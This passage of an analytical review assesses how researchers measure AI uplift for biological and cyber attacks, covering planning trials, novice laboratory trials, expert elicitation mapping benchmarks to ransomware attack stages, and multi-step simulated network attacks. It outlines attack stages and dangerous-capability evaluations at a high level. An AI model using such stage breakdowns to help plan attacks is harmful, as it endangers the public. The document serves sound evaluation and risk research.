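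The tools' feedback was also less reliable than the robot's error messages. An error message reliably means that the agent's code won't load, but a biological prediction may be wrong or measure something irrelevant to the task. In one scenario where the tools were poorly suited to the goal, four of the eleven models that answered ended up with worse designs than they started with. An agent therefore needs to judge which feedback to trust, a skill that the robot runs barely tested.

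Wang and colleagues argue that only ABC-Bench's screening task addresses dual-use concerns, and that its agents have only general-purpose software, which cannot assess whether a design has hazardous properties. The second criticism is fair, although ABLE already gives agents more specialised tools. The first is less convincing. Liu and colleagues explain that people could also misuse fragment design, and three models refused that task in at least half of their attempts. An attacker has to complete ordinary technical steps as well as overtly dangerous ones, so a test of a pathway should include both.

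## Human trials of written plans and laboratory work

Agent tests such as ABC-Bench leave out the person who would choose the goal, do the laboratory work and judge the results. To study that person, researchers can run a trial in which one group has an AI model and web access and another has web access alone. Comparing how well the groups do measures uplift directly. The best-known trials follow the stages of an attack, or of harmless work that resembles one, but they demand different skills because some only have participants write a plan, while others have them work in a laboratory.

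### RAND's study of whole plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial of attack planning that used two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three people played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a full plan for one of four scenarios. Four teams used only the internet, and eleven also had one of the models.

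Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (*B*) and for operational feasibility (*O*). Mouton and colleagues combined these into a viability score,

*V* = √(*B* × *O*).

A plan with flawless biology (9) and unworkable logistics (1) scores 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. This rule is sensible because an attack fails if either part fails.

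The plans written with a model were not significantly better or worse than those written without one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time.

But the trial could only have detected a very large effect. In a simple comparison of four teams with eleven, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if the model made plans better by about 1.6 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average plan and one that beats 95 percent of the others.

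Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models could not assist with planning a biological attack. Walsh (2024) quotes a stronger conclusion from the study's publication, that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack by a non-state actor. A non-significant result from 15 teams can't support either claim. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the teams' different backgrounds and approaches probably affected the plans much more than access to a model did.

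Two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey, later took the opposite view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they use examples to argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples can show that a model gives such guidance, but only a comparison group can show how much more the guidance helps than a web search would.

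### OpenAI's five written tasks

Each RAND team wrote one plan covering every stage. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with a separate written task for each of five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation and release. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet.

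Experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness, without knowing who had used GPT-4. Accuracy depended on whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness on whether it included the tacit details needed to carry them out. An answer that missed an early step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it.

For safety, OpenAI based each task on a different agent and process, so nobody could use the answer to one task in the next. The same was true of ABC-Bench.

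| Group | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

None of these gains was statistically significant. With 25 people on each side, a comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. OpenAI describes the uplift as mild at most and too uncertain to be conclusive.

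OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions without refusing. Their larger gains may come from this difference in models rather than from knowing what to ask. The gains in completeness are also hard to interpret, because language models write long answers, while people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find.

The results by stage suggest that a model might matter most for magnification and formulation, where GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. This would be important if it held up, but with two groups and five tasks there are ten comparisons, and one or two could look impressive by chance.

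### Later planning trials at Anthropic and Amazon

In 2025, Anthropic ran a written planning trial for its model Claude Opus 4 that focused on acquiring a biological weapon. The trial compared participants who used the model with an internet-only baseline. According to Ho and Berg, the baseline score was 25 percent, and Anthropic would have treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of "significant additional risk".

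This threshold is puzzling because five times 25 percent is 125 percent. If scores were capped at 100 percent, even a perfect plan would be only a fourfold improvement. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores or the marking scheme, so outsiders can't tell whether a model could have reached the threshold or what a plan scoring 25 percent was missing.

The trial was one of ten biological evaluations that Anthropic reported for the model. The company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. Ho and Berg think the precaution was largely justified, although they don't consider the existing evaluations strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons.

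Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial in 2026. They report that 527 non-experts produced usable plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, although the group sizes in their table add up to 531. Biology participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have a degree in the subject. The researchers gave them an agent and a target, so the plans covered only the later stages, from acquiring resources to carrying out the attack.

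Some participants had a pre-release AI model from the start, and others had only the internet. A third group wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model the next. This design measured creating a plan separately from improving one, which proved useful because in at least one type of attack the two scores moved significantly in opposite directions.

At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security scored each plan without knowing how its author had produced it. The technical experts rated every stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The terrorism and security experts estimated how likely the attacker was to complete each stage and avoid the authorities. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" if at least one rating rose by at least 10 percent of its scale, for both new and revised plans, and the rise was statistically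 significant.

By this standard, the model provided material uplift only for radiological attacks. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers retested it. For chemical attacks, experts rated 69 percent of the model's instruction as expert-level, but the trial did not confirm material uplift. Good instructions from a model therefore don't guarantee a much better plan, perhaps because participants could find enough information elsewhere or didn't use the instructions well.

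The negative result for biology is less reassuring than it looks, because the test can miss a large relative increase from a low baseline. The experts' lower average estimate of the chance that a model-assisted biological plan would lead to a successful release was 7 percent. Even if the model had doubled this chance from 3.5 percent, the increase would have been well below the required 10 points, although the plan could have passed on another rating. Anthropic's rule has the opposite weakness because it requires a fivefold improvement, which is easiest to achieve when the baseline is low and impossible when the baseline is above a fifth of the maximum score.

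No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the second-day improvement in revised plans could come from having more time. Gupta and colleagues reduce this risk by also requiring an improvement in plans written from scratch.

### What a good written plan shows

A good plan shows that a person working with a model can choose the right steps, order them and fit them to the available money and equipment. Planning trials can also cover stages that researchers cannot safely or legally let people carry out.

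The score doesn't measure how well a participant understands the plan, since they can copy much of it from a model. A participant who understands little may be unable to adapt when a supplier is out of stock or an experiment fails. Experts also have to guess whether somebody could carry out a plan, as they do with B3's answers. Gupta and colleagues consider this the most fundamental limitation of their trial.

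Planning and laboratory ability may also matter mainly in combination. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimates the risk in a scenario where AI systems enable more science graduates both to make a complex pathogen and to design a worrying attack plan. A planning trial provides evidence only about the second condition.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

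*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half were in biological fields.

The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants first practised pipetting (measuring and moving small volumes of liquid). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and multiplying), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

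The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, which might otherwise have blocked some answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, learn to use the equipment and correct their own mistakes, with no limit on attempts. The tasks were based on the stages of a workflow, but each one required factual knowledge, planning, troubleshooting and manual skill. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

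| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Difference (points) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 of 76 (77.6%) | 63 of 77 (81.8%) | +4.2 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | +13.6 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | −2.8 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | +6.3 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 8 of 77 (10.4%) | +3.8 | 0.290 |
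| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | −1.4 | 0.759 |

The counts for pipetting, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement follow from the differences and ratios that the researchers published.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main result. Only nine people completed all three, and one more success in the model group would have made the two groups' rates almost identical. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, ranging from the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter to the models raising it 2.6-fold.

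Even these nine people did not carry out a continuous workflow. For safety, the researchers made the tasks independent, so nobody produced the virus from DNA they had made themselves. The completion rate therefore measures success at three separate tasks, and probably overestimates how many people could have completed them as one workflow.

The evidence of benefit is strongest for cell culture. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 6 percent of the time, just above the conventional 5 percent cut-off. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. However, the researchers ran a separate statistical test for each of the four tasks that followed pipetting. If those tests were independent and the models had no effect, at least one would give a P-value this low roughly one time in five.

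Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7 percent against 62.5) and statistically significant. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because attendance could depend on how well the work was going. People who kept attending in the group with a model might therefore differ from those who kept attending in the group without one.

### How much the trial could detect

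The researchers had expected much higher success rates than the trial produced. They planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference reliably. Experts and experienced forecasters also greatly overestimated the rates, predicting 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them.

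With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a worrying effect. If the models had truly doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a completion rate of about 17 percent, about a quarter of the time.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, novices with AI models and the internet would succeed about 1.4 times as often as novices with the internet alone (95 percent interval: 0.74 to 2.62). If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with both, with an interval of about 15 to 52.

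The estimate implies about an 85 percent chance that the models help at least a little. It also makes a very large average effect unlikely, which is evidence against claims that these models made novices several times more capable in the laboratory. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, such as starting work, requesting the right materials and producing a correct sample. The model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning. This suggests that models help people start and make progress even when they don't finish.

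However, the 21 successes are not independent, because someone who completes the fifth step of a task has usually completed the previous four. A few capable people can therefore raise the group's result on many steps at once. The result also depends on which steps are chosen. On the intermediate goal for virus production that the researchers had registered in advance, the groups were nearly level, at 13.0 percent with models and 13.2 percent without.

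### Why cell culture and cloning differed

When planning the trial, the researchers expected models to raise success by 5 points on cell culture and 27 points on cloning. In the trial, success with models was 13.6 points higher on cell culture and 2.8 points lower on cloning.

Records of participants' conversations with the models suggest why. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, where much of the work is routine and a general answer can be good enough. For cloning, the models had to analyse particular DNA sequences and recommend specific fragments and the chemicals for joining them, and they often got these wrong.

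Participants with models submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. A troubleshooting test might not have revealed that the models didn't improve these choices, because participants needed a correct design before troubleshooting.

The later results for cloning show a similar pattern. In the model group, 22 people produced at least one nearly correct piece of DNA, compared with 18 in the internet group. But only 12 of the 22 produced both required pieces without errors, compared with 14 of the 18. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with models helping more with general procedure than with precise details.

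A result for the whole cloning stage therefore combines a skill the models had with one they lacked, which matters for predicting what better models would do. Agents that can write and run code later scored well on the DNA design task in ABC-Bench, which requires similar analysis. With such an agent, novices might have much less difficulty choosing fragments, but they would still have to carry out the experiment.

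### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial of the same kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Researchers there asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. The task took three days, and each person could try twice.

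On the first attempt, three people with o1 finished, compared with one without it. After both attempts, four people with o1 had finished, compared with three without it. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a final result at least this favourable to the o1 group half the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

Most failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right density before triggering production of the protein. Results by day show where people got stuck, but not whether they misunderstood the instructions, measured badly or chose a poor sample.

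Finishing the steps didn't guarantee the right product. Seven people completed every visible step, but laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for only five of them, three with o1 and two without. The other two might have believed they had succeeded if nobody had checked.

The researchers learned more from watching people than from counting successes. In preparatory work with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, the model often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes people asking GPT-4o for help with standard laboratory tasks, which may be the same work. o1 seemed to avoid the mistake, but some participants found that its long answers slowed them down.

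The researchers recommend using tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because AI can't improve results much when most people succeed anyway. This works only if some people can complete the tasks with AI. In the Active Site trial, almost nobody in either group succeeded, which makes it hard to tell from success rates whether AI helped.

They also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Everyone then contributes data on every segment, including those that few people would otherwise reach. However, such a trial no longer measures whether people can complete the whole sequence without help, so researchers would ideally report results for both the individual segments and the whole sequence.

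### Why strong test scores led to small gains

The Active Site researchers chose their models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, VCT and a test of cloning problems. Leading models already matched or beat experts on such tests, so the small gains in the laboratory need an explanation.

Lack of manual skill doesn't seem to have been the novices' main obstacle, although their preference for YouTube suggests that they needed to see the work done. A text-based model can't supply manual skill, so if novices had mainly lacked that, the models should have helped least with the most hands-on tasks. Instead, the largest gain was in cell culture, which depends heavily on hands-on know-how and which more than half of the internet group managed. On pipetting, people with models typically needed five attempts to succeed, compared with eight for the others. Written advice may help with manual work by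 telling people what to practise and which mistakes to look for.

Novices may also have asked poor questions or missed wrong answers, problems that expert-written tests largely avoid. About 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, even though the models could examine photographs of participants' work. The model group also became less confident during the trial that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that models would have helped.

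People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. A one standard deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the estimate is very uncertain, the amount of use is a poor measure of the quality of the questions, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

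Novices made large gains on the computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, so they can clearly get useful answers from models when somebody else has written the problem down. Nobody does this for them in a laboratory. The contrast between the two trials is therefore consistent with both manual difficulties and poor questioning, but not with novices being unable to use models at all.

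Model errors are the best-supported explanation for the cloning result, because they appear in the conversations. This explanation is less convincing for virus production and RNA measurement, where the models may have helped but few people in either group finished.

Because the trials compare models with the internet, a model could give excellent advice on cell culture and still provide little uplift if a beginner could learn the same thing from a good video. Some gap between test scores and uplift would therefore remain even if the models made no mistakes and novices asked perfect questions.

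These explanations probably all contribute, but we can't tell from the trial how much each one matters. Researchers could find out by giving some novices a model and an experienced person to phrase their questions, and others a model and a person to do the difficult manual steps. If the first arrangement helped much more, better interfaces could greatly increase uplift without improving the models' knowledge of biology.

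### Applying the results to newer models

Developers have since released stronger models than any in these trials. The Active Site participants mainly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The trial is good evidence about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but its upper limit of 2.6 times does not apply to the models of late 2026. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

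Better models would reduce some obstacles more than others. They may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and understand vague questions better, and users will probably get better at asking them. It's less clear how much better models would improve a novice's manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* excluded tools that automate laboratory work, which could let a novice skip some manual steps.

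Trial conditions also differ from those of an attack. Ho and Berg point out that laboratory trials may overestimate the risk if the task is too easy or the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. Trials may also underestimate the risk, because attackers could be more motivated and spend far longer than eight weeks. The Active Site participants also could not study at home or ask anyone for advice.

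Laboratory trials take too long to repeat for every new model, so the Los Alamos researchers suggest running large trials occasionally to find exactly where models help, then building quicker tests of those points. Based on the cloning results, evaluators could collect the questions that novices asked about a harmless cloning task and check whether newer models recommend the right fragments and materials. A higher score would show that one obstacle from 2025 had become smaller, though somebody would still have to do the experiment.

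## From cyber benchmark scores to the success of attack steps

In biology, evaluators still rely mostly on judgement to infer the risk of an attack from test scores. In cybersecurity, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have tried to quantify this inference. They asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a stage of an attack with help from an AI system that could solve particular test problems. The method links skills directly to attack stages, because the problems test skills and the experts estimate the probability of success at each stage.

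### A pilot with five hacking challenges

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive emails to staff at a large company, gets into its systems, installs malicious software, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. Experts estimated the chance that the group would develop and deploy the software, assuming that the emails had already worked and that the group had full access to a language model's abilities. Professional forecasters had put the chance without a language model at 25 percent.

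The test was Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. Unlike WMDP's multiple-choice cyber questions, they require a working solution. Each challenge's difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five challenges, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest the language model could solve. They had 15 minutes to read about the challenge, make an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it.

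The estimates ranged from 30 to 35 percent for the language models of early 2025, and from 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

The second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. On the fourth challenge, the final estimates were 55, 60 and 60 percent in one group and 33 and 33 percent in the other. The group with the higher estimates argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. The other group argued that each challenge is an isolated problem, whereas real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a language model well for such work.

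Both groups could be right. Criminals with little technical skill have the most to gain from a model that solves hard problems, but they may also be the worst at combining its solutions.

The figures for the harder challenges come from only five people, because some experts dropped out and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts also influenced one another. One member of the first group raised an estimate from 40 to 55 percent after the discussion. With only two groups, we can't tell how much of the split reflects different views of hacking rather than who happened to be in each group.

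One expert gave a lower estimate for a two-hour challenge (40 percent) than for a 42-minute one (45 percent), because the expert thought the longer one was more tedious and needed less creativity. This is sensible, and it shows that a challenge can be harder without being more relevant to the attack step.

### Dividing a ransomware attack into tactics

The larger paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, followed in December 2025. In it, Murray, Quarks and colleagues cover nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. They calculate the expected damage per year in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

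To estimate each attack's chance of success, they divide it up using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", or objectives, such as getting into a network or moving through it. They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack.

In their most detailed scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. Eleven of the 14 tactics apply. The researchers estimate that, without AI, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Total losses are therefore about $102 million a year.

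The researchers then linked each uncertain step to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software weaknesses for which companies had offered rewards.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Benchmark | Why the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting into the network) | 60% | BountyBench | Includes attacks on public-facing software |
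| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | BountyBench | Realistic working environment |
| Privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) | 70% | BountyBench | Includes tasks aimed at this step |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% | Cybench | Neither benchmark fits well; a few tasks use several servers |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | Cybench | Includes cryptography |
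| Extortion (getting the victim to pay) | 30% | Cybench | Neither benchmark fits well; cryptography gives some indication |

The first five figures multiply to about 11 percent, and the other technical steps reduce this to 6.4 percent. The researchers account for the chance of payment separately.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached worked on this scenario. They saw five tasks from each benchmark, in order of difficulty, and considered ten quantities, such as the number of attackers or the chance of success at one step. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each quantity at each level of difficulty. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers.

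Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken far too much of the experts' time, so for the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. The resulting spread of outcomes preserves the experts' disagreement, which a simple average would hide. Using one expert's answers at a time also makes sense because an expert who expects AI to help a lot at one step may expect the same at others.

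### Results and disagreements

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and state espionage, where expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates, which removed some rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. The method therefore caused at least part of the fall, so the fall is poor evidence that AI makes these attackers less effective.

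In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for individual steps, differing by 6 percent on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts'. In some cases the human experts' estimates implied an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did. The human experts disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

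Much of the uncertainty about total damage concerns how many people would attack, how often, and at what cost to the victim. Skill benchmarks provide little evidence on these questions. Some experts in the workshop argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical, because established groups demand deposits and care about reputation.

Views on the steps themselves varied too:

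- **Initial access:** The experts generally agreed that solving the easier tasks would hardly help an attacker, while solving the hardest could bring success close to certainty.
- **Lateral movement:** Estimates were widely spread. An attacker can move through a network by exploiting software or by deceiving staff, and an AI system might be good at only one of these.
- **Extortion:** This produced some of the strongest disagreement, because the experts couldn't agree on whether a system that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

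The final ranges are very wide. For the ransomware scenario with the AI systems of late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of a successful attack ran from 0.4 percent at the 5th percentile to 15 percent at the 95th. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see more value in publishing specific figures that others can dispute, which seems right. The pilot's range of 40 to 65 percent is not very useful as a forecast, but it helps to know why it is so wide.

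### The weak link in the conversion

The benchmarks sort tasks by subject and difficulty, but the risk calculation requires the chance that a step succeeds under realistic conditions. One important difference is that mistakes carry little penalty in a benchmark. An agent can try twenty wrong approaches to a puzzle and still get full marks if the twenty-first works. Some experts pointed out that the same trial and error in a company's network could set off alarms.

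Success also depends on the target. Several experts argued that how a company has set up its security mostly determines an attacker's chance of gaining wider permissions. An AI system's score doesn't measure how many companies have set up their security well.

The experts also had to assume that a system that could solve one task could solve every easier one, which isn't always true of real systems. BountyBench has no built-in measure of difficulty, so the researchers used language models to rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best agent with published results had solved five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three that were much harder.

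Experts need a rule like this to consider five levels of ability instead of every possible combination of results, but it discards information about which skills the agent has. An agent that can solve the 41st task but not the first may be excellent at one kind of problem and poor at another, and someone estimating its success at a particular attack step would want to know that.

Language models could make the estimation cheaper, but they don't remove this weakness. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated both cyber studies with panels of simulated experts. (Fritz also co-wrote the December 2025 paper.) The panels' estimates agreed with those of the human experts on most quantities. Their predictions of withheld benchmark scores also correlated with the actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models tested.

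This is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores from other scores and a description of the agent. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody knows the true chance of success at a step, and human and simulated experts could make the same mistake. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the withheld agent was better than all the agents the panel had seen. Forecasts about future AI systems involve the same kind of extrapolation.

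### Five steps at 80 percent

Even with a correct probability for each step, researchers need to know how the steps are related. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

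or 33 percent.

Suppose that all five steps depend on one skill, such as reading unfamiliar code, and that 80 percent of attackers have it. Those who have it succeed at every step, and the rest fail at every step. The success rate is still 80 percent for each step, but it is also 80 percent for the whole attack. At the other extreme, the whole attack's success rate would be zero if each attacker failed at exactly one step and the failures were spread evenly over the five. The five separate scores are the same in all three cases.

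Real attacks probably lie between the first two. Steps can succeed or fail together because they require the same skills, and also because a target company that neglects one defence has often neglected others.

In general, the chance of completing every step is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of passing each step given success at the earlier ones. If 80 percent of attackers pass the first step, and those still in the attack pass each of the four later steps 95 percent of the time, the total is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65 percent. The conditional figure for later steps would stay at 80 percent if the steps were independent and rise to 100 percent if they all depended on one shared skill.

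The cyber risk models use a simplified form of this rule. Murray and colleagues asked the experts for the chance of success at each step, given success at the previous step and a particular benchmark result. They multiply these chances without assuming that the steps are independent. Considering only the previous step works if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones. This is a reasonable approximation for many attacks, but the researchers acknowledge that attackers may use tactics in a different order or return to the same one several times.

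The method also relies on experts estimating each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. If asked how likely attackers are to encrypt a company's files, one expert might say 80 percent, thinking only of attackers who have already taken over the network, while another might say 10 percent, thinking of all attackers who try to get in. Multiplying the 10 percent by the probabilities for the earlier steps would count failures at those steps twice. Lorenz and Fritz traced one gap between the human and simulated estimates for the ransomware scenario to a similar ambiguity. When they clarified the question and repeated the exercise, the estimates became consistent.

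The experts' uncertainty can also be shared between steps. Suppose an expert thinks that each of the five steps has either a 70 or a 90 percent chance of success, depending on how well benchmark skills carry over to real networks. If the program draws a value for each step separately, the average chance of completing the attack is 33 percent. If it draws one value for all five, the average is 38 percent, and the results are far more spread out because the chance is always either 17 or 59 percent. The December calculation appears to link the steps only through the benchmark score and the choice of expert, so it may miss some of this shared uncertainty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, lists tools that could help, including copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together.

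### Multiplying steps in biology

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, apply multiplication more directly. They asked a small, openly available language model with weakened safeguards for instructions related to biological and chemical weapons, and divided its answers into steps. MOCET multiplies the steps' probabilities of success, which assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, an assumption the cyber models avoid.

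A program estimates each step's probability of success from the 20 most similar items in a collection of earlier results, which draws on question sets such as WMDP. This requires a larger inference than in the cyber studies, because such question sets mostly test knowledge.

Two raters with doctoral-level training also judged how likely the instructions were to succeed. For one agent, MOCET's estimate was 1.18 percent and the raters' was 16.5 percent. For another, MOCET's was 0.82 percent and the raters' was 0.5 percent.

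We might expect the first gap if the steps are related and MOCET ignores that. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps quickly lowers the result. For example, twenty steps at 80 percent each give about 1.2 percent. But the second result goes slightly the other way, and two raters are too few to settle which figures are better.

MOCET also assumes that the user asks only once, can't check the answer and doesn't compare several answers. If an attacker could notice a failure and had one more independent try at each step, the chance of completing a step would rise from 80 to 96 percent, and the chance of completing five steps would rise from 33 to 82 percent. Retries are less useful to a hacker who risks detection, or to anyone who can't tell that a step has failed.

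Kim and Potluri argue that their method is robust because deviations of about 10 percent in the step probabilities change the final score by only about 1 percent. Their calculation replaces steps of varying difficulty with an average, so the deviations cancel out. It doesn't cover errors that all go in the same direction. If the true chance of success at each of five steps were 88 percent instead of 80, the chance of completing all five would be 53 percent instead of 33, and the relative error would grow with every further step.

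Kim and Potluri estimate harm by multiplying the chance of success by the average casualties in past attacks, which gives about 19 expected casualties per attempt for the second agent. They then multiply by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, to get 568 a year. The annual figure has little meaning because it treats every mass murder as if it were an attempt to use this weapon. They describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates and suggest using them to compare safeguards. This more modest use still requires the errors to be similar before and after the safeguards change.

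### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Evaluators can avoid some of these assumptions by having one agent attempt a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated company network for this purpose. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of the network.

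Each Cybench challenge starts afresh, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next, whereas in the AISI simulation, what the agent finds or misses early on affects its later steps. If it overlooks a password, for instance, it may be unable to log in to another machine hours later. The simulation therefore also tests whether the agent can join steps together, which the sceptical group in the 2025 pilot thought isolated challenges left out.

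It also requires high reliability. An agent with an independent 80 percent chance of passing each step, and no retries, would complete all 32 steps less than once in a thousand attempts.

AISI's researchers compared models released over 18 months. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), the average number of attack steps completed rose from 1.7 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens raised the number of steps by up to 59 percent. A score therefore depends partly on the evaluator's token budget, and a determined attacker might use a larger one.

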